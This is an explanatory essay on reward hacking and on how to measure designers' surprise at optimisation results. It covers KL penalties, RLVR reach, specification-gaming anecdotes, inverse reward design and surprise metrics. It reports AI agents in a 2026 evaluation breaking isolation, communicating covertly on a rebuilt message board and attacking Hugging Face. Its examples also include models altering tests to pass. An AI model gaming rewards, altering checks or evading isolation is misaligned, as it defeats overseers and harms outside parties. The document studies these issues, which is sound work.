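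The occupancy measures also have to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output as the logarithm of the ratio between the occupancy measures. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that the discriminator had received too little training, so policies still visited states and actions the reference policy never reached. Training it for longer greatly reduced those visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the discriminator detected no such visits, but it may have missed rare ones. Correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the true reward in states that policy never visits, so the worst case there has no limit.

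### Staying close to an imitation

A language model's reference policy is usually an imitation of people. Designers may trust people never to do certain things, but the KL penalty measures distance from the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Suppose people never take some action, but an imitation trained on limited data gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of people from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. Replacing KL with χ² doesn't help, because χ² is also zero for two identical policies.

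Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Any such hypothesis can be amended by adding the clause "after event E, do whatever maximises the reward". If E has never happened, the amended hypothesis fits the data just as well and loses weight only for being longer. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the amended version gets at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

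A policy that follows the clause therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it runs. For a 30-bit clause, the divergence is at most 21 nats. More data on human behaviour removes this opportunity extremely slowly, because there is always some simple event that has never happened.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment, although no real model is such an imitator. Mixtral, an open language model, generated a student's replies in a conversation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, generated the teacher's lines and received more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

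With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scorer rated its empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher said nothing only some of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose plain Mixtral's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

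Completely adopting a behaviour found in one in 22,000 conversations uses about 10 nats of divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the policy probably diverged more from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, silence became no less frequent, even though the divergence per token fell. They conclude that engineers should watch the total divergence.

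The researchers propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it requests help from a person. If the true description of people's behaviour is among those hypotheses, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to people. The researchers had no practical way to compute the imitator.

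### Training is supposed to change behaviour

Any rule that keeps a policy near its reference can also exclude improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some tasks their floor never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists that uses only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. For reasoning models, the objection has become a dispute among researchers over whether reinforcement learning produces solutions that the base model (the model before this training) could not have found. Engineers train these models on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks of the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

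A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so saying that it "could not" give a particular reply only makes sense for a limited number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, count a question as within reach if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers is correct. A question with a one in 8,192 chance of being solved on each attempt still has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 8,192 attempts, so some questions will seem to be gained or lost by luck.

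In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Base models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers.

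Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their base models question by question. One small model, trained for an unusually long time, solved 48 questions that its base model had missed but failed 175 that the base model had solved. On hard graph-colouring problems, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

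A KL penalty does little to stop a policy from losing replies that the reference policy could give. A policy that drops replies making up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, has a KL divergence from it of only 0.69 nats. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

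*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a base model given many attempts has many chances to guess the answer. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at every number of attempts. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

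Later results mostly favour the view that training makes solutions the base model could already produce more common. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model got 29 problems right only after training, but its base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team then cancelled a longer run.

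Bangera and Gupta (2026) take the same view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, although the share of problems their small model solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is a slight expansion on the test that Yue and colleagues used. The models in these comparisons are also fairly small, and *What Broke & Why* cautions that its result may not apply to much longer training on more varied tasks.

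The main reason to expect a limit is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a problem with no correct attempts gives the model no success to learn from, and proposes a structured order for the training problems. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) instead trains a separate copy of the model to look for unfamiliar solutions, because rewarding novelty in the main model damaged its other abilities. Weakening the KL penalty also lets the model reach more solutions, but *SAGE* (2026) warns that this often leads to reward hacking or lower first-attempt accuracy.

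*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked, by improving steps it could already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole chain about once in 170,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time.

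The total KL divergence in this example is about 8 nats. Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to fall silent within a similar divergence, 10 nats, so the size of the change does not distinguish a model that has learned to solve a problem from one that has learned to exploit its reward.

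## Surprise as a mismatch with the designer's model of the task

KL divergence and other distances between policies don't depend on what anyone expected. Suppose a base model had always written a certain exploit into one program in 50, and none of the designers had noticed. The exploit would be fairly ordinary relative to the reference policy, but it would still surprise the designers when they found it, because it would conflict with the designer's model, meaning what the designers believe about the task.

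The designer's model of the task has three parts. Designers have beliefs about the environment, such as how a simulator handles collisions or which files a program can reach. They have in mind a set of possible solutions, usually a small one. They also have beliefs about what a high score would show, for example that a program that passes every test can sort a list. A solution is unexpected if it conflicts with the designer's beliefs about the environment or the score, or if it is not among the solutions they had in mind.

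### The boat race

Designers rarely publish their assumptions, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) states one. Researchers were testing reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They had assumed that a high score would mean success at their informal goal of finishing the race.

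The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

In a hypothetical example, a normal race lasts 100 seconds and passes 25 targets, while a boat that circles past three targets every 10 seconds hits 30 in the same time, 20% more. Anyone who had done this calculation would have expected the circling, but the researchers had little reason to do it while they believed that a high score meant a finished race.

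DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each state has a fixed value and the agent earns the difference when it moves between states, so circling earns nothing overall. An engineer who knew this rule could have predicted that the boat might circle somewhere without having seen the lagoon.

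Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which each part of the designer's model failed:

| Part of the model | What the researchers believed | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Robots in the video game NERO have to walk around walls | Robots that wiggled up the walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the game engine |
| Solutions considered | Digital organisms can't sense where a trail of food ends, so even the best will take one penalised step too many | An organism that counted its steps and stopped at the end |
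| What a high score shows | A neural network that eats the right objects has learned which ones are poisonous | Networks that ignored the objects and ate every second one, because food and poison always alternated |

The parts overlap. The researchers who trained the eating networks also had a false belief about the environment, because they hadn't noticed the alternation.

Designers can also be wrong to distrust a score. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. They expected a test of every possible case to expose a fault in the scoring, but the program passed every case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

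### Emergence relative to a model, and the emergence test

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and robots, discussed this kind of mismatch as emergence. In the early 1990s Peter Cariani defined "emergence relative to a model" as a physical system behaving differently from how an observer's model of it predicts. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère quote this definition in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999) and add that anyone who accepts it should write down their expectations beforehand.

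One objection to Cariani's definition is that it covers breakdowns as well as solutions. In a case from Lehman and colleagues, a change to a simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of a robot arm. Evolution then took five times as long as before, and the resulting arm reached its targets by whipping its elbow around so that inertia turned the whole robot. Both the delay and the whipping fit the definition because they deviated from the researchers' model, but only the whipping was a solution.

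Ronald and colleagues propose a test with three conditions:

- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language $L_1$.
- Observation: the observer, who may be the designer, is fully aware of the design but describes the running system's global behaviour over time in a language $L_2$.
- Surprise: the two languages are distinct, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour isn't obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

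Langton's ant is one system that passes. It moves on a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right; on a black cell, it paints it white and turns left. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that continues in one direction forever. A person can know both rules and still not see why the highway forms.

Luc Steels called his robot's wall-following emergent because he had programmed the robot only to seek walls and avoid obstacles. Ronald and colleagues reply that it doesn't pass the test for emergence, because anyone who knows about those two behaviours can easily work out that the robot will follow walls.

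Whether something counts as emergent therefore depends on the observer. Simulated birds that flock by following three simple steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues accept that they may no longer pass the test, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. The test also excludes many exploits, because its observation condition requires the observer to be fully aware of the design. The NERO developers, for example, didn't know about the bug that let robots climb walls.

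### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned her remark into a test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives its conditions. An artificial agent $a$, designed by a person $h$, passes if and only if:

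- $a$ outputs $o$;
- the output results from processes that $a$ can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
- $h$, or someone with $h$'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how $a$ produced $o$.

The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) states the last condition more fully, requiring the explanation to refer to the agent's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

Riedl reports the objection that no machine can pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could explain its output given enough time. The objection also covers learning systems, since the same person could work out what data would have led to the output.

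The Lovelace Test is also a poor guide to what designers expect, because predicting an output is different from explaining it. Bringsjord told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) takes the opposite view, that programmers usually don't know what their algorithms and training data will generate. GenProg's "repair" of a sorting program, which made it return an empty list, was unexpected, but it fails the test because the researchers could explain it once they had looked at the code and the tests. An engineer may also expect a language model to solve an equation without being able to explain how it does so.

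### Improbable solutions and unimagined ones

The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Riedl cites, describes surprise as finding that something you believed highly improbable has happened. Tom Ray's experience with Tierra, a world of self-copying programs he built in 1990, fits this description. He expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies, including parasites, appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Ray had hoped for such a result but had thought it unlikely to come so soon.

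Boden's description fits less well with a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their own copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The other students had probably never thought of this, rather than having considered it and judged it unlikely.

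Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness. A probability model starts with a list of possible outcomes and assigns a number to each event built from them. An event outside the model has no probability, which is different from having a probability of zero. Someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and should be willing to bet on that at any odds, while someone who has never thought of the event has no opinion about it. So a designer who never imagined an exploit can't honestly say afterwards how likely they had thought it was.

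Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add the missing event, because it only moves probability among events already in the model. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation called reverse Bayesianism. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), if $\pi_0$ gives a person's probabilities before they become aware of something new and $\pi_1$ gives them afterwards, then

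$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_0(E)} = \frac{\pi_1(F)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

whenever $E$ and $F$ are events that the person already knew about and the denominators aren't zero. All the old probabilities change by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them stay the same.

Suppose a designer gives the racing boat a 60% chance of finishing quickly, a 20% chance of finishing slowly after detours for targets, and a 20% chance of never learning to finish. The designer then learns that circling is possible and gives it a 50% chance. Under the rule, the other three probabilities shrink to 30%, 10% and 10%. The rule doesn't determine the 50% or supply an earlier probability for circling.

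*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) objects that people can learn something just by becoming aware of a possibility. A designer who finds out about the lagoon learns that points come from targets, not progress. That should make detours seem more likely relative to a quick finish, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the odds at three to one. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also argue that growing awareness can reasonably change the relative probabilities of old possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for this by adding a step in which the person also learns from the discovery. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which that step changes nothing.

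*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that someone who decides what another person becomes aware of may disclose things strategically. A contractor might mention only the risks that justify a higher price, so a client should ask why the contractor mentioned them.

*Unforeseen Evidence* distinguishes two ways awareness can grow. Refinement divides a known possibility more finely, while expansion adds possibilities that weren't in the model. The robot that walked on its elbows is an example of refinement. Its designers had in effect given zero foot contact a probability of zero. They hadn't imagined walking on elbows, so they hadn't assigned it any probability.

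Designers can also know that their list is incomplete. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) reports that Karni and Vierø later extended their approach to people who know they may be unaware of some possibilities. A designer might reserve a 5% probability for "something I haven't thought of". That 5% covers circling boats, crashed opponents and everything else missing from the list, so it isn't the probability of any one of them.

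Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, make a related distinction for engineers. A company that installs mail carts that follow painted lines wants no surprises, but one that evolves a robot to collect litter should expect some, though it can't predict which ones. They call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise birthday party. They reserve "surprising surprise" for results that leave the observer completely taken aback.

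### Inverse reward design

Even if designers can't list what they have overlooked, a robot might be able to infer where their instructions are unreliable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, and wants it to prefer the dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it.

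The robot treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote for each type of terrain and $w^*$ the weights that describe her true objective. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each terrain that a robot would cross if it followed $\tilde w$ in the environment Alice had in mind. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

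where $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. She is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in that environment. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$.

Alice's environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the true weight on lava drops out of the exponent. It also drops out of the normalising constant, which sums the same expression over every reward Alice could have written, because none of those rewards would have led the robot over lava. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, seeing Alice's reward therefore leaves its belief about lava unchanged, however carefully she chose the weights for dirt and grass.

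This uncertainty helps only if the robot takes it into account when planning. Suppose that each step costs 1 point, and that the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10. A four-step route crosses one lava cell, and a safe route takes eight steps. The short route scores −4 on average and the safe route scores −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. But the short route could score as low as −14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the safe route.

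Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain during training, but one sensor's reading for lava resembled grass and the other's resembled the target. The inference couldn't determine which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

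In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each cell. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, but much less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for anything new, so it could label a lava cell as a target.

The robot must therefore be able to represent what Alice overlooked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no linear reward would fit Alice's wishes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also requires a prior over possible true rewards.

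Worst-case planning can also make the robot miss rewards. In the numerical example, it would avoid the unfamiliar cell even if the cell contained gold worth 10 points. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other forms of caution, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be more useful.

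The boat race shows another limit of inverse reward design, which assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment for which the designer chose it. If that environment is the actual game, optimising the score leads to circling, so the method would infer that the researchers probably wanted the boat to circle. To infer what they did want, it would need the game as they pictured it, in which boats with high scores finish the race. The formal definition allows this, because it refers to the environment in which the designer believes the agent will operate, but nobody had written down their picture of the game in a form that a program could use.

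### Whose model counts

Alice works alone, but hundreds of people may contribute to training and testing a large model. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

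The designers were wrong about how isolated the environment was and about some of the tasks, which turned out to be impossible to solve in the intended way. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or understand why the communication mattered, so the messages were unexpected to them, though not to everyone at the company.

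The last condition of the Lovelace Test refers to anyone who knows what the designer knows, which suggests comparing a solution with a stated body of knowledge instead of a named person. To judge whether OpenAI could have foreseen the July events, we should pool what all of its staff knew. To understand why the response in early July fell short, we should consider only what the people in charge of it knew.

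Even a correct model of the task might not have been enough to predict what the agents did. OpenAI reports that many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found it. The continued attacks did not improve their scores, so an engineer who knew exactly how the scorer worked would have had no reason to expect them without also knowing about the agents' mistake.

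### Hindsight and familiarity

Reports of surprise are nearly always written after the event, when hindsight makes readers underrate the surprise. The collection by Lehman and colleagues is also biased in the other direction, because they asked researchers for surprising stories and selected the best of 90 submissions. It therefore can't show how often optimisation surprises people. Ordinary research papers can't show this either, since they tend to describe the final successful experiment and omit the surprises along the way.

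Hindsight also affects what investigators find. After the July incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve the monitors that search its models' written reasoning, then applied them to earlier training. They showed unauthorised communication becoming more common during one training run. This doesn't mean that staff would have noticed it with the monitors they had at the time.

Recording expectations in advance avoids much of this. Ronald and colleagues suggest adding expectations to the design condition of their test. Similarly, in Riedl's replacement for the Lovelace Test, a judge sets the agent a creative task, such as telling a story with a particular plot, and can choose requirements the judge expects it to fail. If the agent succeeds, the choice of task is evidence of what the judge expected.

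Whether a solution was unexpected depends on what its designers believed when it first appeared, and whether a repeat is unexpected depends on what they have learned since. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system that the agents had used for their messages, which erased the board, and then restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new board. The company had seen the behaviour before, but those in charge did not yet understand it well enough to expect it again.

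Ronald and Sipper describe a surprise that lasts longer. The designer of their imaginary litter robot knows from tests that it collects 72% of the litter, so the result no longer surprises them. But they still don't understand how the robot does it, and are amazed every time they think about it.

Learning about one exploit may also do little to prepare designers for the next. Krcah, whose work appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high they raised the block that started closest to the ground. To his surprise, some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and as the head fell, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

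## Measuring surprise in bits

Designers who record their expectations in advance can measure their surprise. Suppose a language model must write a program that solves a puzzle, and training rewards it for passing a set of tests. Before seeing any output, the designer assigns a probability of 0.90 to the intended algorithm, 0.09 to brute force (trying every possible answer), 0.009 to a stored table of the tests' answers and 0.001 to altered tests.

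### Surprisal

The oldest measure is surprisal, or Shannon surprise, which *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines as the negative logarithm of an event's predicted probability. An event $y$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 P(y)$ bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

| Solution | Designer's probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Intended algorithm | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Brute force | 0.09 | 3.5 |
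| Stored table of answers | 0.009 | 6.8 |
| Altered tests | 0.001 | 10.0 |

All four programs pass the tests, so each gets 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which depends on how rare it is to score at least as high. Surprisal distinguishes them because it uses the probability the designer gave to each solution. A solution with high surprisal can still be good. For example, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo was improbable but excellent.

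Surprisal also doesn't distinguish important events from trivial ones. Suppose the designer expects the model to name its main variable after one of 1,024 nouns, all equally likely. Whichever noun the model picks has a surprisal of 10 bits. By this measure, naming the variable "walnut" is as surprising as altering the tests, although the name wouldn't matter to the designer.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, illustrate this objection with a dartboard on which every landing point is equally likely. Any given result is very improbable, but nobody learns anything from it. In *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016), a driver parks next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. This is very unlikely, but the driver isn't surprised because they had no expectation about the neighbouring car.

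Residual information surprise corrects for this by subtracting the surprisal of the most probable outcome. With this correction, altered tests score 9.8 bits and "walnut" scores zero. The correction works only because the nouns are equally likely. If the model used the name "result" one time in eight, a name with a probability of 1/1024 would still score 7 bits. Wang and colleagues add that the formula requires an all-knowing observer who can supply the highest true probability.

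### Changes in belief

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise and sorts them into four families. Surprisal belongs to the family that measures how badly someone predicted an event. The other families measure how much the event changes a person's beliefs, how strongly it suggests that the environment has changed, and how much it conflicts with a belief the person holds confidently. Some of the 18 definitions are interchangeable. For example, $1 - P(y)$ always ranks events in the same order as surprisal, so an experiment that depends only on the ranking can't distinguish them.

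Bayesian surprise measures the change in belief. If $P(M)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $M$ before the event and $P(M \mid y)$ is its probability afterwards, then

$$S_{\text{Bayes}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(M \mid y)\,\|\,P(M)\big) = \sum_M P(M \mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(M \mid y)}{P(M)}.$$

According to Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre's *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013), Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who developed this theory, called the unit a "wow".

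Suppose the model can alter the tests only if it has permission to write to the test files, and the designer gives a probability of 1% to the model having this permission. If the overall probability of altered tests is 0.001, a model with permission alters them one time in ten. Seeing altered tests raises the probability of permission from 1% to 100%, so the Bayesian surprise is $\log_2(1/0.01) = 6.6$ bits. The name "walnut" is equally likely with or without permission, so seeing it doesn't change the designer's beliefs and its Bayesian surprise is zero.

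Surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains once the person has updated, a decomposition given in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*. For altered tests,

$$9.966 = 6.644 + 3.322.$$

The last term is $\log_2 10$, because even a model with permission would have left the tests alone nine times in ten. For "walnut", all 10 bits are remaining uncertainty.

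The two measures also differ when an event repeats. Once the designer knows the tests can be changed, a second case of altered tests still has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's example of a television that suddenly shows static. The first frame is a big surprise. Every later frame is an equally improbable pattern of dots, but a viewer who already knows the set is showing static learns nothing more. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* reports that some neuroscientists for this reason call the Bayesian quantity "model updating" and keep "surprise" for surprisal.

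### Reversing the divergence

Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise with the two distributions the other way round, and Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perception of Surprise*, note that Itti and Baldi allowed both versions. For altered tests, the reversed version is

$$0.01\,\log_2\frac{0.01}{1} + 0.99\,\log_2\frac{0.99}{0} = \infty.$$

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in an environment that doesn't change, the reversed version equals the average of the surprisals under each hypothesis, weighted by the old beliefs, minus the overall surprisal. The reversed version is infinite here because the designer was 99% sure of a hypothesis under which altered tests were impossible, and an impossible event has infinite surprisal.

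The infinity disappears if the designer allows for some other cause, such as a logging fault that reports a change to the tests when none occurred. If the fault has a probability of one in a million, the reversed version gives 9.8 bits. If the probability is one in a billion, it gives 19.7 bits. The original version gives 6.6 bits in both cases. The original is the better choice here because hardly any designer could say which of the two probabilities applied.

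### Changed circumstances and confident beliefs

Training environments change, and a designer may have formed beliefs about an earlier version. Bayes-factor surprise compares how probable the event would be if the designer went back to their initial beliefs, $P_0$, with how probable it is under their current ones:

$$S_{\text{BF}} = \frac{P_0(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Suppose the designer first gave a 50% chance that the tests could be changed, then lowered it to about 1% after seeing 44 programs that did not change them. The probability of altered tests fell from 0.05 to 0.001, a ratio of 50. The probability of the name "walnut" did not change, so its ratio is 1. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the increase in surprisal, which is 5.6 bits for altered tests and zero for the name.

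Modirshanechi and colleagues show how to turn the ratio into a probability that something has changed. If a change has probability $p_c$ before each observation, its probability afterwards is

$$\frac{m\,S_{\text{BF}}}{1 + m\,S_{\text{BF}}}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

If the initial probability of a change, $p_c$, is 1%, altered tests raise it to 34%, while "walnut" leaves it at 1%. A designer who sees altered tests should therefore check whether a colleague has recently edited the file permissions.

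Faraji and colleagues wanted a measure of surprise that also depends on how committed a person is to a belief. In their example, two coworkers are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One gives the first candidate a 75% chance and the second 25%, while the other has no idea and gives each of the four 25%. If the second candidate gets the job, the surprisal is 2 bits for both coworkers, but Faraji and colleagues argue that the one with a definite opinion should be more surprised.

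Their confidence-corrected surprise compares a person's current beliefs with those that a newcomer, who started with no preference among the hypotheses, would form from the event alone:

$$S_{\text{CC}} = \sum_M P(M)\,\log_2\frac{P(M)}{\hat P(M)}, \qquad \hat P(M) = \frac{P(y \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} P(y \mid M')}.$$

Suppose each candidate has one hypothesis favouring it, and that hypothesis assigns a 1% chance to every other candidate. The measure then gives 4.2 bits of surprise for the colleague with an opinion and 3.0 bits for the one without.

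| Measure | Altered tests | Variable called "walnut" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 10.0 bits | 10 bits |
| Bayesian surprise | 6.6 bits | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise, reversed | Infinite | 0 |
| Bayes-factor surprise, as a logarithm | 5.6 bits | 0 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Infinite | 0.9 bits |

The 0.9 bits for "walnut" are an artifact of the confidence correction. A newcomer who saw the name would still give even odds that the tests could be changed, whereas the designer is 99% sure that they can't. The formula counts this difference as surprise, although the name has nothing to do with it. It adds the same amount for every uninformative event, so a designer could subtract it.

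### Events that call for an explanation

Philosophers have long discussed why some improbable events seem to need an explanation. If a die is fair, the sequences 1642346124 and 5555555555 each have a surprisal of 25.8 bits, but only the second makes people suspect that the die is loaded. Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an event is surprising only if it leaves the assumptions that made it seem improbable "substantially diminished in probability". Unlike the mixed sequence, the fives make it less likely that the die is fair.

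Dan Baras, in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, shows that Horwich's wording contains two separate conditions: the event disconfirms background beliefs, and some rival hypothesis would make the event highly probable. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001 and lowers confidence in the background beliefs from 90% to 50%. It meets the first condition, but its probability if those beliefs are false is only 0.005, so it doesn't meet the second.

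Altered tests also meet only one of the two conditions. The belief that the tests can't be changed falls from 99% to zero, but the event's probability under a rival hypothesis $K$ can't exceed $P(y)/P(K)$, which is 0.001/0.01, or 10%. Baras points out that this limit can make intuitive cut-offs impossible to meet. No event can qualify if "improbable" means below 0.001, "highly probable" means above 20%, and a rival must have a prior probability above 1%.

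He has deeper objections to both conditions. He argues that the first gets the order wrong, because people doubt the die on the grounds that the fives call for an explanation, so the doubt can't be what makes them call for one. The second is too easy to meet, because someone can always invent a magician who controls the die and loves the sequence 1642346124. Excluding rivals with negligible prior probability solves this, but then Bayes' rule is enough without a separate principle about striking events. If a rival starts at 1% and gives the event a probability of 90%, and the event's overall probability is 1%, Bayes' rule raises the rival to 90%.

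These objections matter to philosophers who want to argue from strikingness alone, for instance that the laws of physics look designed. They hardly weaken the coding example, because the designer doubts the tests on the basis of a specific fact about file permissions and would be content to rely on Bayes' rule. The invented magician is still a useful warning, since anyone can make up a reason why a model would favour walnuts.

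According to Bhogal's (2024) review of Baras's later book, *Calling for Explanation*, Baras came to think that people should drop the idea of strikingness and rely on Bayesian reasoning and past experience, such as having found that simple patterns usually have causes. Bhogal replies that this experience isn't independent evidence, because people used their sense of what was striking to decide which past patterns had causes.

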